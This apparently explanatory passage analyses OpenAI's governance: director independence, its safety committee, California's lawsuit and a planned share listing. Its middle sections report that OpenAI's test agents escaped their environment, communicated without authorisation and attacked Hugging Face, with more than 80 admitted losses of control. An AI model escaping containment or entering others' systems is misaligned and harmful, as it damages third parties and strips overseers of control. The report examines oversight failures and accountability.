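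### Directors with other interests

The terms require most of the PBC's directors to be independent, and the board itself decides who qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all on the PBC's board of nine.

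That leaves three directors without such ties, and a majority of nine is five. One of the six is Altman, who can't count as independent because he runs the company. So OpenAI meets the requirement only if it treats at least two of the other five as independent:

- Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models;
- Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a large customer;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres;
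- Vélez and Vince.

It may be reasonable to count some of them. A bank that buys ChatGPT subscriptions has no obvious reason to want unsafe models, and its chief executive would be unlikely to gain much personally from one more contract. It is more worrying when OpenAI pays a company in which OpenAI's own directors hold shares. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from Musk's trial showed that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held shares in Cerebras. The journalist Lia Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to look into the contract.

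The contract may still have been a good one, since OpenAI badly needs chips. The important facts are who approved it and whether Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision. OpenAI had not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, which would at least show what the rules were.

### What did the safety committee do about Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

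The best evidence that the committee works comes from before the incident. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified on 12 May that it had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed. He said it had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. So a committee of part-time directors slowed a company in a close race. But the public doesn't know how long the delays lasted, why they happened or when. The committee already had the power to delay releases in September 2024, so one or both of the formally requested delays could have come before the October 2025 terms.

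OpenAI's researchers later traced unauthorised communication between the agents back to 12 May, the day Kolter testified. Staff noticed some of it that month but did not understand its importance. On 27 June, the people responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later.

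OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. If its members knew and let the tests continue, the problem was their judgement, and the nonprofit could replace them. If nobody told them, even excellent members could not have acted, and the committee needs its own staff and a right to hear about incidents quickly. The October terms would not have helped much in that case, because they entitle Kolter to see whatever the PBC's directors see about safety, and managers might not have informed the directors either.

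Not For Private Gain marked OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. The incident alone can't show a breach, because the rule covers what directors consider, and employees made the known decisions in June and July. Those employees may have misjudged the danger without thinking about profit. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need board minutes or testimony showing that directors allowed risky tests because waiting would cost money.

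The agents also caused the damage before OpenAI had released the model to anyone, and the terms don't clearly let the committee stop a test. After July, the nonprofit has a strong reason to make that power explicit in the contract.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. In August the company paused some training and testing of Astra, its most capable model, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

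OpenAI held back a finished model, as supporters of nonprofit control had hoped it would. If the committee demanded the pauses, they are good evidence that the terms work, but its role in these decisions is unclear. OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to stop, since they had just lost control of their agents and several regulators were watching. If the managers chose to pause, that shows OpenAI can be careful after a public failure, but it is less reassuring about how the company would handle a danger that only its own testers had noticed.

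OpenAI's written rules were also out of date. The company had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a "critical" level of dangerous capability, but when it decided that Astra had reached that level in cyber operations, it had not changed the framework since April 2025. The framework still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and in the meantime it chose safeguards for Astra as it went along.

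In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and SB 53, California's AI safety law. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level in certain fields, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. The Hugging Face agents were running in internal tests, so the new document, though easier to enforce than the first, covers less of what went wrong.

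### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September and told a conference that month that it was "a top priority for our office", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. News reports disagree about when he subpoenaed OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* says September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says October. Bonta's lawyers later referred to "subpoenas", so he may have sent one in each month.

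On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had the tests under control. His lawyers blame a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and write that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK noted that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

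The state makes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems.
- Its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the AP that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

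Pusateri has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's case was worse, because OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own environment and worked together in large numbers. Similar failures elsewhere also don't refute the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

### Is Bonta enforcing the October 2025 terms?

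Neither claim depends on the terms, because both rest on laws that would apply even to an AI company not controlled by a charity. Bonta's lawyers don't mention the memorandum in their opening summary of the case. If they use it as evidence, for example to argue that OpenAI's promises about safety were misleading, the court might have to decide what "safety and security issues" means. OpenAI might also have to hand over the committee's contract and minutes, which would answer questions Not For Private Gain has been asking since November 2025.

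If the memorandum plays no part, the outcome of Bonta's lawsuit may not show whether OpenAI kept its promises, whoever wins. He could still sue separately over the terms in the same San Francisco court. The memorandum left him all his other legal rights, so the present lawsuit is not a sign that he has given up on the memorandum.

Bonta has good reason to start with the consumer law. To win under the memorandum, he would probably have to show what directors knew and considered, and he says OpenAI has refused to tell him. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, it reflects badly on the October terms, which require senior executives to meet his office every quarter and give it timely information. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

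The possible penalties look small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is nothing to a company valued at $852 billion. The total could be far higher if the judge counted each person whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants court orders that change how it tests models. An order of that kind could do more for safety than any fine, and OpenAI would have to obey it whatever its directors thought of the costs.

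Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. This makes sense if the Foundation is responsible for safety, as the terms provide, but it would pay any penalties out of charitable assets. It also owns over a fifth of OpenAI Group, so it would bear part of anything the company paid. A case about the directors' own duties could instead ask a court to remove those who had failed in them.

### Other regulators and critics

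Delaware is not a party to the lawsuit. Jennings could act separately under the terms she agreed with OpenAI, but no finding by her office on the company's compliance is publicly known.

Other governments have also relied mostly on consumer protection. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that 42 attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection. By November at least eight states were suing over harm from ChatGPT, including harm to children. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Not For Private Gain gave the company partial credit for its commitment to reduce risks to teenagers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

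Tyler Whitmer, who helped write the April letter, has moved in the same direction. He is one of the lawyers behind Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a November case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX AI companies. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Since they are suing all the main American labs, OpenAI can't complain of being singled out. It would also struggle to repeat its earlier suggestion that its critics are helping Musk, because SpaceX is his company.

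Hinton and Bengio did not sign the September review and are not plaintiffs in this case. Neither appears to have commented publicly on California's lawsuit.

### What would a share listing change?

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so selling additional ordinary shares would not in itself remove that right. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing.

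The nonprofit's ordinary stake would probably shrink, as it may have done already. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26 percent to

26 × (1 − 122 ÷ 852) = 22.3 percent.

If the company then sold new shares equal to a tenth of its enlarged stock, the nonprofit would have about 20 percent and the other shareholders 80 percent. To remove a PBC director against the nonprofit's wishes, holders of about 83 percent of the other shareholders' stock would have to agree, compared with 90 percent in October 2025. That majority would still be difficult to assemble, especially among thousands of small investors who may not vote.

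OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5 percent stake. OpenAI hasn't said whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones. If the shares came from the nonprofit, it would lose more than a fifth of its holding, while the other investors would lose nothing.

A stock market listing would make it much easier for investors to sue over the balance between profit and mission. Until then they need 2 percent of the shares, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but after a listing $2 million worth would be enough. Most of those who sued would probably want more profit, and directors might become more cautious about spending on the mission, except on safety, where the terms protect them. But a charity could also buy $2 million worth of shares and sue the directors for neglecting the mission.

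A stock market listing could also force OpenAI to disclose more than it has under the October terms. American securities rules require a company selling shares to the public to say which directors it considers independent and to describe large deals in which directors or executives have a personal interest. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public.
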